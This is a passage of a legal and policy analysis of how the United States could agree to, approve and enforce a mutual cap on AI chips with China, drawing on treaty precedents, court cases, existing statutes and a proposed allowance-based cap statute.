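| Treaty | 67 | 11 | 21 |
| Ordinary bill | 60 to end debate | 4 | 14 |
| Bill protected from a filibuster | 50 and the vice president | 0 | 4 |

For trade agreements, Congress created the protection in the last row. Under trade promotion authority, also called fast track, both houses committed to vote yes or no on a bill to implement a trade agreement, without amendments or a filibuster, if the executive branch had met certain requirements. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States made 16 comprehensive free trade agreements between 1985 and 2020, and that Congress used these rules to approve all but the one with Jordan.

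The last version of trade promotion authority expired on July 1, 2021, and Congress had not renewed it by September 2025. Renewing it might not help a compute cap, because the old law covered tariffs and other trade barriers, while a cap would limit what American companies may own at home. Congress would probably have to write a new procedure for a compute cap.

A new procedure would require a bill, which opponents could filibuster. In June 2015 the Senate ended debate on the last renewal of trade promotion authority by 60–37, with exactly the number of votes it needed. Supporters of a cap would therefore still need 60 votes, but they could seek them before companies knew their quotas and before there was a text to attack. Some senators might agree to guarantee a vote on an agreement they had not yet decided to support.

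Either house can also undo the guarantee of a vote by changing its own rules. In April 2008 President George W. Bush sent Congress a trade agreement with Colombia against the wishes of the House leadership, and the House voted to suspend the deadline for considering it. China would therefore be taking a risk if it made concessions in return for a promised vote.

Budget reconciliation, another way around the filibuster, would not work for the cap itself. Senators can use it only for provisions that change federal spending or revenue, and any budget effect of a cap on privately owned chips would be incidental.

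### The SALT I Interim Agreement

The closest arms control precedent is the Interim Agreement that Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on May 26, 1972. It came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) and restricted the number of launchers for long-range nuclear missiles for five years. On the same day they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defenses against such missiles.

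Nixon sent the ABM Treaty to the Senate and the Interim Agreement to both houses. The State Department (1972) told him in a letter that the Interim Agreement was "limited in scope and time" and would apply only while the two countries negotiated a fuller treaty. A background text published by the Aerospace Corporation (2021) calls the agreement a "holding action." Approval by both houses also satisfied the 1961 arms control statute.

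The House approved the agreement on August 18 by 330–7, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566* (1972). The agreement caused more conflict in the Senate, where Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, objected that it allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States. The limits for missiles on submarines were 950 for the Soviet Union and 710 for the United States, according to the text on the Federation of American Scientists website. The administration answered that the United States led in other areas, such as bombers and missiles with several warheads. Jackson replied that in a permanent treaty "technology cannot substitute for numbers," according to commentary reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972).

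His amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The Senate adopted it on September 14 by 56–35, as Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824* (1972) records. The House accepted the Senate's version 308–4 on September 25, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 594* (1972). Nixon signed the joint resolution on September 30, just over four months after the Moscow summit, and the agreement took effect on October 3.

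Jackson's amendment showed both governments what the Senate would expect next, though it did not change the agreement and its wording did not legally oblige the president to do anything. President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings at Vladivostok in 1974. Members of Congress could attach a similar request to a compute cap without reopening its terms. The fictional compute ceilings are already equal, but a senator who thought this had made the United States lose its lead might ask for a higher American ceiling in the next agreement.

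The SALT I Interim Agreement shows that Congress can approve a major five-year arms limit with a rival power by joint resolution. But the agreement could take effect only if the ABM Treaty did too, as the State Department's letter noted, so 34 senators could have stopped both by voting against the treaty. A compute cap sent to Congress by itself would not give 34 senators that power, and senators might resist the use of a joint resolution for that reason. SALT II, the fuller agreement that followed, went to the Senate as a treaty in 1979 and never came to a vote.

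While approval was pending, the two governments also promised not to do anything the agreements would prohibit, unless one of them gave notice that it would not go ahead. Nixon could keep that promise by himself because the limits, like those in New START, applied to government weapons, not private property.

### NAFTA and the lawsuit against it

Congress approved NAFTA by ordinary legislation in November 1993, by 234–200 in the House and 61–38 in the Senate. A treaty would have needed two-thirds of the 99 senators voting, or 66. The disability rights convention received the same Senate vote in 2012 and failed because President Barack Obama had submitted it as a treaty.

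The Made in the USA Foundation, a group that promotes American products, and the United Steelworkers union later sued, arguing that NAFTA was a treaty and therefore void without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. In 1999 a federal district court in Alabama heard the claim on its merits and upheld the agreement. In 2001 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit vacated that ruling and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case. It held that whether a commercial agreement like NAFTA is a treaty requiring Senate consent is a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

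The appeals court left NAFTA in force without ruling that Congress had used a valid procedure. Its reasoning would help the government if a cloud company challenged a compute cap on the same ground. But the ruling binds only the federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and the company could argue that an agreement that provides for foreign inspectors and limits the national chip stock is not an ordinary commercial agreement.

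### Can a statute always replace a treaty?

Legal scholars disagree about whether agreements approved by Congress are interchangeable with treaties, meaning that Congress can approve any agreement that the Senate could approve as a treaty. Bruce Ackerman and David Golove argued that they are in *Is NAFTA Constitutional?* (1995), and Oona Hathaway took a similar position in *Treaties' End* (2008). Laurence Tribe rejected this view in *Taking Text and Structure Seriously* (1995). John Yoo argued in *Laws as Treaties?* (2001) that the right form depends on the agreement's subject.

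One premise of interchangeability is that the Constitution's treaty procedure is optional. The Treaty Clause sets out how the president makes a treaty but does not require every important agreement to be one. Another clause distinguishes treaties, which states may never make, from "agreements or compacts," which they may make if Congress consents. So the framers evidently knew of international agreements that were not treaties.

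Tribe accepted that lesser agreements exist but thought the important ones must win a two-thirds vote in the Senate. He argued that the two-thirds rule would protect very little if a president could avoid it by choosing another procedure. The rule also lets a minority of states block a commitment that threatens their interests, because every state has two senators regardless of population, and a House vote does not give them that protection.

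A second premise is that Congress has the power to approve agreements. The Constitution lets it regulate foreign commerce and pass laws necessary and proper for carrying out federal powers, including the president's. Supporters infer that Congress can join the president in making an agreement on any subject it may regulate. Tribe replied that the power to legislate at home does not automatically include the power to make commitments to foreign governments. Yoo accepted the inference for subjects within Congress's own powers, such as trade. He even thought agreements on those subjects should be approved by statute, because a treaty would let the president and Senate make commercial rules without the House. But he thought a treaty was needed if an agreement went beyond Congress's powers or covered an area where the president has independent authority, such as arms control.

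The third premise is based on history. Ackerman and Golove conceded that Americans had not originally treated the two forms as interchangeable. In their account, this changed in the 1940s, when politicians and voters feared that a minority of senators might keep the country out of a peace settlement, as one had after the First World War. In 1945 the House passed a constitutional amendment to let majorities of both houses approve treaties. The Senate never adopted it, but that summer both houses approved American membership of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank by ordinary statute. Ackerman and Golove saw this as a lasting constitutional change. Tribe objected that the country had not amended its Constitution.

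Yoo noted that presidents have generally used statutes for trade agreements and treaties for arms control, alliances and human rights. Hathaway thought this pattern owed more to historical accident than to principle. Between 1980 and 2000 the United States made 375 treaties and 2,744 other agreements, and she found no consistent division between them by subject. She recommended approval by both houses for nearly all important agreements, partly because this gives the House a vote and partly because a single statute can both approve an agreement and implement it.

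### Where a compute cap would fall

Under Ackerman and Golove's view, a compute cap could be either a treaty or an agreement approved by a majority of both houses. Hathaway would probably agree, since she reserves treaties mainly for subjects outside Congress's powers, and a cap on cloud companies falls well within its power over commerce. Tribe would probably demand a treaty, because an agreement that let China's inspectors into American buildings and limited a major industry for five years would be hard to call minor.

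Yoo's approach gives a less clear answer because the cap resembles both trade regulation and arms control. Quotas for private companies and chip relief both regulate commerce. But the United States would be making the agreement for national security reasons, and the cap would also cover the Pentagon's chips, so the Senate's claim to approve arms limits as treaties might apply.

The negotiators could reduce the overlap by excluding military data centers. The agreement would then look more like commercial regulation, but either government could evade the ceiling by transferring chips to its armed forces. The negotiators could instead cover military chips in a separate treaty and private chips in an agreement submitted to both houses, much as Nixon divided the 1972 agreements. However, if neither could take effect without the other, the president would again need 67 senators.

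Judging by the precedents, a statute would probably be enough. The case is strong for the commercial provisions but weaker for the security provisions, where the main example, SALT I, was concluded alongside a treaty.

The dispute would also matter less for the companies than for the promise to China. Congress can limit chip ownership under its commerce power whether or not a valid international agreement exists. If a court somehow held that the agreement should have been a treaty, the quotas could still stand, as long as the statute did not make them depend on the agreement's validity.

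China would have a good answer if a later US administration tried to escape the agreement by arguing that it should have been a treaty. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, says that wrongly using an executive agreement in place of a treaty would not ordinarily be a "manifest" constitutional violation, because it is uncertain when Senate consent is essential. The Congressional Research Service notes that a Senate lawyer took a stricter view in 1975, suggesting that an agreement might have no force if the other country should reasonably have known of the defect. That argument would be hard to make about an agreement that both houses had approved.

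### Approving a deal the president has already made

Congress sometimes votes on an agreement that the president never submitted. One example is the trade agreement with Taiwan that the Biden administration signed on June 1, 2023, which covered customs procedures, regulation, services, corruption and small businesses. The agreement did not change tariffs, and the administration did not ask Congress to approve it.

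Congress passed a law approving it anyway. The law allowed the agreement to take effect only after the president had consulted Congress and made certain certifications. It also declared that the president "lacks the authority to enter into binding trade agreements absent approval from Congress."

The terms for the next stage of the talks with Taiwan were stricter. No further agreement under the same initiative could take effect unless Congress passed a law expressly approving it, and the public had to have at least 60 days to read the text before the president entered into it. Congressional committees would see American negotiating texts before Taiwan did, and some members could join the US delegation. The approval requirement had a precedent in 1947, when Congress approved the agreement on the United Nations headquarters and required the president to submit certain supplemental agreements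 for approval as well.

President Joe Biden signed the Taiwan law but objected to parts of it. He said he would disregard its rules on sharing texts and including members of Congress in the delegation where those rules interfered with his constitutional power to negotiate. He did not object to the requirement that Congress approve further agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service.

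If a president signed the fictional compute agreement alone, Congress could respond in a similar way. It could approve the 10 million ceiling, add the companies' quotas, and require another vote before any lower ceiling, extension beyond five years or further chip relief took effect. The bill would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. He might accept the restrictions on future deals because he would have no quotas to show China without the statute.

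## What a president can promise and deliver alone

A president can sign an internationally binding agreement with China without Congress. This is called a sole executive agreement, and it rests on powers the Constitution gives the president directly, such as conducting diplomacy and commanding the armed forces. But to make the four companies in the fictional example give up 2 million H100-equivalents, he would also need authority over private industry, and he has very little without a statute.

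### The steel seizure case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike nationwide. President Harry Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons, so he ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled for them 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to give such an order had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither had granted it.

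Later courts have relied more on a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's authority was strongest when Congress had authorized his action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when Congress had opposed it. The steel seizure was in the weakest group because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it. Jackson also rejected the idea that the commander in chief of the armed forces commands the country's industries too.

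An order to give up AI chips would at best fall in Jackson's uncertain group. Truman could cite a war and an imminent strike, and he wanted to keep the steel mills running. A president enforcing a compute cap alone would be ordering companies in peacetime to stop using equipment they had lawfully bought, in order to keep his promise to a foreign government.

### Agreements that settle claims

Presidents have more freedom when they settle financial disputes with other countries. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt recognized the Soviet government, which agreed to transfer to the US government its claims to certain Russian property in the United States, including money that a Russian metal company had deposited with the New York banker August Belmont before the revolution. The US government sued for the money, but a federal district court dismissed the case because New York's policy was not to enforce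 foreign confiscations. In *United States v. Belmont* (1937), the Supreme Court held that Roosevelt's agreement did not need the Senate's consent and overrode the state's policy.

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) concerned the deal that freed 52 American hostages in Iran. President Jimmy Carter agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, said Iran owed it about $3.4 million for work on a planned nuclear power plant, and it challenged the deal. The Supreme Court found that an emergency statute authorized the transfer of Iranian assets but not the suspension of lawsuits. It upheld the suspension anyway, mainly because Congress had long accepted that presidents settle such claims.

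*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) concerned an agreement that President Bill Clinton had made with Germany on compensation for victims of the Nazis. California required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that California could not enforce this law because it conflicted with the president's policy of settling the claims through negotiation.

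A president defending a compute cap would point out that Dames & Moore lost a valuable legal right under an agreement Congress had never approved. But the firm could still take its claim to the new tribunal, and presidents had been settling such claims since 1799. Presidents have no comparable record of using agreements to shrink an American industry. In *Medellín*, Chief Justice John Roberts described the claims cases as covering "a narrow set of circumstances."

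A 1953 case is a closer analogy to a compute cap. A federal appeals court struck down an executive agreement with Canada that was meant to support prices for American farmers by keeping imported potatoes from being sold as food. The court reasoned that the Constitution gives Congress the power over commerce. The Congressional Research Service cautions that the court may not have needed this reasoning, because Congress had already prescribed a different procedure for harmful food imports.

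Recent administrations have tried to avoid the problem by making what the Congressional Research Service calls "hybrid" trade agreements. Congress does not approve these agreements, which seem to rest partly on the president's own powers and partly on powers that existing statutes give officials. A president who wanted a compute cap without Congress would need to find enough of those statutory powers.

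### Are privately owned chips "armaments"?

The 1961 arms control statute could work against the president. It requires a treaty or further legislation for commitments to limit "the Armed Forces or armaments of the United States in a militarily significant manner" (now 22 U.S.C. § 2573). If AI chips are armaments, a president who agreed to the cap on his own authority would be acting against the will of Congress, where Jackson thought presidential authority was weakest.

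There is a reasonable case that they are, because the chips have military uses and a territorial ceiling would cover Pentagon data centers. The same section also provides that nothing in the chapter authorizes the government to interfere with firearms that people keep for purposes such as self-defense and sport. Congress would have had little need to add that assurance if it thought arms control could affect only government property.

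But "armaments of the United States" most naturally means weapons that belong to the government. A nearby section on which programs agencies must report to the State Department lists armaments separately from "technology with potential military application." A cloud company's chip fits the second description much better. This argument is not conclusive either, because the second category also mentions weapons systems, which are plainly armaments.

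A court would probably decide that ordinary commercial chips are not armaments. The Pentagon's own chips are a harder case, but Congress added the words "militarily significant" in 1994, which leaves room for small limits on them.

The prohibition also covers only actions that a president takes under a statute. He might claim that it does not apply to an agreement based purely on his constitutional powers, but this would help him little, because he would still need a statute to make the companies comply.

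### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorization from Congress before they accept that a general statute gives the executive branch a power of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine to block a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people and the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans.

A compute cap would probably be large enough to count as a major question. Two million H100s would cost around $62 billion at the price of about $31,000 each that MIRI's draft implies, and the Supreme Court has treated a case with nearly $50 billion at stake as a major question.

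The most recent important case is the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs on most of the world under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets presidents "regulate" imports in a declared emergency. On February 20, six justices held that the power to "regulate" did not include a power to tax. They also described *Dames & Moore* as "exceedingly narrow."

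However, the six disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Roberts relied on it, and only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The three dissenters argued that the doctrine should not apply in the same way to foreign affairs. Roberts rejected that argument for tariffs, because the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress alone, but he left open how the doctrine might apply to other powers.

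So no majority applied the doctrine to an emergency measure that involves foreign policy. A president could try to win over the three dissenters and the three justices who did not use the doctrine, some of whom have read broad regulatory statutes generously. The companies would answer that a limit on American data centers is domestic regulation, even if a president adopts it to satisfy China. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the doctrine would require Congress to pass new legislation before agencies could license AI models. A cap on the hardware would very likely require new legislation too.

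### What existing statutes reach

| Source of authority | What a president could do with it | Risk under the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Block chip imports and rentals to foreign customers | High if the order worked as a national cap |
| Defense Production Act: information | Count chips and inspect data centers | Fairly low |
| Defense Production Act: allocation | Direct scarce chips to particular uses | High for a permanent ceiling |
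| Export control law | Tighten or loosen controls on chips going abroad | Low for exports, high for domestic ownership |
| Federal contracts | Set terms for companies that sell to the government | High if the terms covered a company's whole fleet |
| Federal permits | Attach conditions to some new data centers | High if the conditions were unrelated to the permit |

IEEPA covers the "holding" and "use" of property. The companies could not defeat a cap just by citing the tariff ruling, because a cap is a prohibition and IEEPA expressly allows prohibitions. But the property must be something "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest," and American companies own the 12 million chips in the example. If foreign customers were renting 300,000 of them, the president could probably stop those rentals, but the companies could immediately offer the same chips to American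 customers.

IEEPA also requires a threat that comes largely from outside the United States. A president could describe Chinese AI as such a threat and argue that containing it required a mutual cap. He would find it harder to show a foreign threat if he had justified the agreement by the danger of AI in general, because American companies own most of the chips.

The president's best use of IEEPA might be to block imports, since most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. He could also ask the Commerce Department to investigate chip imports under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets him restrict imports that threaten national security. Neither measure would remove chips that companies already have, but those chips wear out. Companies commonly write off servers over about six years, so if their chips were spread evenly across those ages, a complete stop to new supply would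 reduce 12 million chips to 10 million in about a year. Most of the chips are fairly new, so it would take longer. American factories could also keep producing chips, and the companies would certainly argue that the import ban was in effect a cap.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives presidents several powers over industry for national defense. Congress last gave it a long renewal in 2019, for six years, according to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024). Most of the act's powers were therefore due to expire in September 2025, and a president can now use them only under a later extension. Congress let them lapse in 1990, just before the Gulf War.

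The Defense Production Act is most useful for counting chips. In October 2023, President Joe Biden used it to make developers of powerful AI models report on their training, their security and the results of safety tests. His order also required owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s in one data center, to report the clusters' location and computing power. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

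Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argues that Biden exceeded his authority because the act is about producing goods the country needs for its defense. Bullock and colleagues find that argument weak, though they agree that demanding ongoing reports in peacetime was unusual. Officials had mostly used the power for one-time industry surveys. The act also lets officials inspect a company's "premises, or property," so it might support American inspections of data centers, but using it to admit Chinese inspectors would be a stretch.

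The act also lets a president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the president could in theory reserve chips for companies that meet certain conditions, but no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. The power is also poorly suited to a cap, which would take 2 million chips out of use without supplying any to the military. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption.

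Conditions on federal contracts would give the president real leverage. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and he could try to make their future federal work depend on staying under a quota. However, the federal purchasing law is meant to make purchasing economical and efficient, and several federal appeals courts ruled against Biden when he used that law to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. The companies might also prefer to lose the contracts, since the largest company in the example would have to give up 800,000 chips, worth about $25 billion at MIRI's price.

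Permits give a president even less leverage, because state and local governments issue most of the permits a data center needs. A president can set terms for building on federal land but cannot easily reopen the permits of data centers already running.

### Why chip relief is easier than a cap

Chip relief is much easier for a president to deliver because Congress has already given the executive branch the power to grant it. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which chips need an export license and who gets one. It can act quickly. In August 2022 it sent Nvidia a letter that immediately restricted certain sales to China, as Bullock and colleagues recount. Nvidia later designed modified chips for the Chinese market, and in October 2023 the department restricted those too, with a rule that took effect within days.

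The department can loosen controls just as easily. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful successor to the H100, to approved customers in China, and the department changed its licensing policy the following month without a vote in Congress. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court gave "the easing of trade restrictions" as an example of something that needs action by the Senate or Congress, but Congress had already acted on chips by delegating the power, some of which it could still take back.

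This makes a one-sided deal far simpler than a mutual cap. Suppose China accepted the 10 million ceiling and inspections, the United States relaxed its export controls, and American companies kept all 12 million of their chips. The president could deliver the whole American side through the Commerce Department. Congress would not need to set quotas, and the cloud companies would have nothing to challenge in court.

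China might agree, because it would not reach the ceiling for years. For the same reason, the United States would get very little. It would help China buy millions of chips in exchange for a limit that constrained China only later. The largest American developers could also keep growing.

In a mutual deal, the president could grant chip relief on signature, but the cap would have to wait for Congress. If Congress then refused to pass it, China would have chips that Washington could not recover, and the American fleet would still be 2 million over the limit. China would be unhappy too, because it would have opened its data centers to inspectors and received only half of what it was promised. The president could reduce both risks by delaying relief until Congress passed the cap, then approving exports in batches after each round of inspections.

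### Joining the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote

President Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change in September 2016 without submitting it to the Senate or asking Congress to approve it. His administration relied on a climate treaty that the Senate had approved in 1992, on existing environmental law, and on the president's own authority.

Negotiators had written the agreement to make this possible. Countries must submit plans for limiting emissions and report on their progress, but they are not legally required to meet their targets. At the end of the talks in Paris, the American delegation noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets and insisted on changing the word to "should." *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* (Nixon, 2026) treats the American emissions pledge as probably nonbinding.

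Obama had pledged to cut US emissions to at least 26% below their 2005 level by 2025. An important part of his plan was an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule that would have pushed electricity companies to shift from coal to gas and renewable energy. The Supreme Court suspended the rule in February 2016, seven months before the United States joined the Paris Agreement, and it never took effect. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held 6–3 that Congress had not authorized the EPA to force such a shift when it told the agency to identify the "best system of emission reduction." The Court treated this as a major question, which required clearer authorization from Congress. The EPA could still regulate emissions from individual power plants.

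A compute cap would start from a weaker legal position than the EPA's limits on greenhouse gases did. The EPA had a statute about air pollution, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that it covered greenhouse gases. No agency has a comparable statute for limiting the number of chips in American data centers.

Market trends also helped Obama. By 2019 American power companies had cut their emissions by about as much as his rule would have required by 2030, partly because gas and renewable energy had become cheap. Companies that want more computing power are unlikely to meet a chip limit without being required to.

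### Company pledges and the White House accord

A president could avoid most of these legal problems by making a nonbinding commitment to China and asking American companies to make matching pledges. Presidents often prefer nonbinding commitments. Nixon quotes three legal scholars who concluded that most of the consequential agreements of the three administrations they studied were nonbinding. The recent Shenzhen understanding on military AI had no published text. Section 2573 would not apply, because a nonbinding commitment does not "obligate" the United States. The president might still have to report the commitment to Congress.

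Around 1970, foreign steel producers wrote to the US government promising to limit their exports to the United States, on the understanding that Washington would not impose quotas. A consumer group sued, and in *Consumers Union v. Kissinger* (1974) a federal appeals court upheld the arrangement because the promises were voluntary and nobody could enforce them. A dissenting judge thought the arrangement still restrained trade and bypassed the procedures Congress had written for limiting imports. Since the promises were lawful partly because they were unenforceable, a president who relied on the majority's reasoning would have to be careful about threatening companies that broke their pledges.

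The companies would also worry about antitrust law, since competitors who agree to limit their capacity can drive up prices. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers some protection by giving companies a defense in antitrust cases when they follow a voluntary agreement approved by the president. This section does not expire with the rest of the act. Bullock and colleagues suggest using Section 708 for agreements to pause or pace the growth of training runs. A pledge to limit chips would be a similar use.

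The closest existing model is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and to have an internal team, an outside evaluator and a board committee check that monitoring. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. Trump called it "morally binding," but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

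The accord shows that a president can get rival companies to make the same public promise without legislation. But promises of audits and oversight are far easier to keep than a limit on compute would be. The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting. These three are among the five largest owners of AI compute, and so among the companies a cap would need most.

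Pledges would also be easy to undermine in the fictional example. If the smallest company refused to give up its 200,000 chips and the others kept their promises, the United States would be 2% over its ceiling. The other three would lose business to a competitor that had given up nothing, and they might not tolerate that for five years. Even if all four kept their promises, they could sell their surplus chips to a fifth American company that had made no pledge, which would leave the national total at 12 million.

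A short freeze is more realistic. The companies could promise not to add chips while Congress considered the agreement, much as Nixon promised to observe the SALT I limits before they took effect. They might well accept this if it kept them from losing ground to each other and they expected Congress to decide within months. The accord leaves room for turning such a pledge into law, since its signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). But a freeze would leave the United States 2 million chips over its ceiling, and China would have little reason to let inspectors in until Congress had voted.

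## The law Congress would have to pass to impose a cap

However the United States makes its commitment to China, the four companies in the example can keep all 12 million H100-equivalents until Congress passes a law setting how many they must give up. Two existing laws already do much of what it would have to do. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 opened private chemical plants to international inspectors. The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020 capped private production of the gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners.

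### Clauses of a cap statute

A workable statute would need at least eleven clauses. The rules on the right are examples of what Congress might write.

| Clause | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Covered chips and facilities | Count every AI chip in a US data center, whoever owns the building |
| Registration | Owners report each chip's model, serial number and location within 60 days |
| Division of the ceiling | The agency issues 10 million allowances, one per H100-equivalent |
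| Licensing | Anyone holding more than 100 H100-equivalents needs a license, and sellers may deliver only to buyers with spare allowances |
| Reporting | Owners report purchases, sales and retirements every quarter |
| Inspection | American officials and international inspectors may enter registered sites to count chips |
| Penalties | Owners pay a daily fine for each chip above their allowances |
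| Responsible agency | The Commerce Department runs the quotas and the State Department deals with China |
| Funding | Owners pay a yearly fee on each allowance |
| State law | States may restrict data centers further but may not exempt anyone from the cap |
| Expiry | The quotas end after five years, or earlier if China commits a serious breach |

A careless definition of covered facilities could let companies evade the cap. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill to stop data center construction, uses a threshold of 20 megawatts as part of its definition, enough to power about 20,000 H100-equivalents. If a cap covered only larger sites, the companies could keep all of their surplus 2 million H100-equivalents by spreading them across 134 sites of about 15,000 each. Congress should therefore apply the cap to each owner's total chips, including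 those of its subsidiaries.

Exempting small owners is sensible, but their chips still count toward the national ceiling. If 5,000 universities and small businesses held 50 H100-equivalents each, they would add 250,000 to the American total. The agency would have to estimate how much exempt compute exists and issue fewer allowances to account for it.

Registration could start quickly because cloud companies already keep most of the necessary records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that these companies track hardware, chip-hours and power use for billing and other business purposes. Meters built into the chips would be harder to fool, but Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy them widely. A five-year agreement could end before the meters were ready, so inspectors would have to rely mainly on counting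 chips and checking records. Licensing would help inspectors because only a few companies sell AI chips in large numbers, and the agency could compare their delivery records with buyers' reports.

### Dividing 10 million among four owners

The simplest division is pro rata, which gives the companies 4.0, 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0 million allowances.

Fixed quotas don't reflect how much each company needs its chips. Suppose the largest company could earn $5,000 a year from each additional H100-equivalent, while the smallest would lose only $2,000 a year by giving one up. (All dollar figures here are invented.) If companies could trade allowances, the smallest might transfer 300,000 to the largest for $3,000 each per year. The largest would gain $600 million a year and the smallest $300 million, and the national total would still be 10 million.

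The government could instead auction all the allowances. At $3,000 each, it would collect $30 billion a year, and the largest company would pay $12 billion a year to keep using 4 million chips it had already bought. In principle the chips would end up with the same owners as under free, tradable allowances, because the companies that value them most would outbid the others. The main difference is that the value of the allowances would go to the government instead of the companies. An auction would also spare Congress an argument over whose past purchases should count, but the companies would fight it much harder.

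With only four large holders, trading has a weakness because a company might refuse to sell to a rival at any price, and a new company might find no seller. Congress could address this by reserving 5% of the ceiling, or 500,000 allowances, and auctioning them to newcomers first. The table shows holdings in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Owner | Before the cap | Pro rata quota | Pro rata quota after the trade above | Pro rata quota with a 5% reserve |
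|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 4.8 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.80 |
| Second | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.85 |
| Third | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.90 |
| Smallest | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Reserve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Total | 12.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.00 |

A new company that wanted 200,000 H100-equivalents could buy that many allowances from the reserve, leaving 300,000 for others. Setting aside the reserve would mean a deeper cut for the four existing owners, about 20.8% instead of 16.7%. Free, tradable allowances with a small auctioned reserve seem the easiest version to get through Congress, since the existing owners keep most of the value and newcomers are not shut out for five years.

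### Replacing old chips under a ceiling

Companies would keep buying chips after the cap began, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. Suppose the third company, with 2.0 million allowances, bought 100,000 new chips that each counted as 2.5 H100-equivalents. It would need 250,000 allowances for them, so it would have to retire 250,000 H100s or buy allowances from someone else.

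If the agency rated the same chip at 2.0 in the conversion table, the company would need only 200,000 allowances, and 50,000 H100-equivalents of computing power would not count toward the cap. Choosing what to measure is also difficult. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak processing rate as the H100 but more and faster memory, which makes it better at running large models. A table based only on peak rate would let a company replace every H100 with an H200 without using extra allowances. The United States and China would need to use the same table and the same procedure for adding new chips to it.

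Congress also has to specify in the statute what happens to the surplus 2 million chips. Inspectors could watch companies dismantle them or seal them in storage. Companies would probably rather move them to data centers in other countries, which a territorial ceiling permits unless the agreement forbids it. They might also sell some to Chinese buyers under the promised chip relief, although few members of Congress would want to defend a law that allowed this.

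### Fines, agencies and state law

A fine works only if breaking the law costs more than obeying it. The chemical weapons statute allows a civil fine of up to $25,000 a day for blocking an inspection, or about $9 million a year. If the largest company kept all 4.8 million of its chips but held only 4.0 million allowances, it would save $2.4 billion a year at the price above by not buying the other 800,000.

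Even the heavier fines in recent AI bills could be too small. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order dangerous AI systems slowed or shut down, has ordinary penalties of up to $2 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That comes to at most $730 million a year. A fine for each surplus chip would grow with the size of the violation. At $20 per chip per day, the largest company would owe about $5.8 billion a year.

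The Commerce Department is the most natural agency to run the quotas. It already licenses chip exports, the other half of the bargain, and handles the industry side of chemical weapons inspections. Some AI bills would instead give oversight to the Energy Department or a new agency. Energy knows more about large computing facilities and secret nuclear work, but it would have to coordinate every export decision with Commerce.

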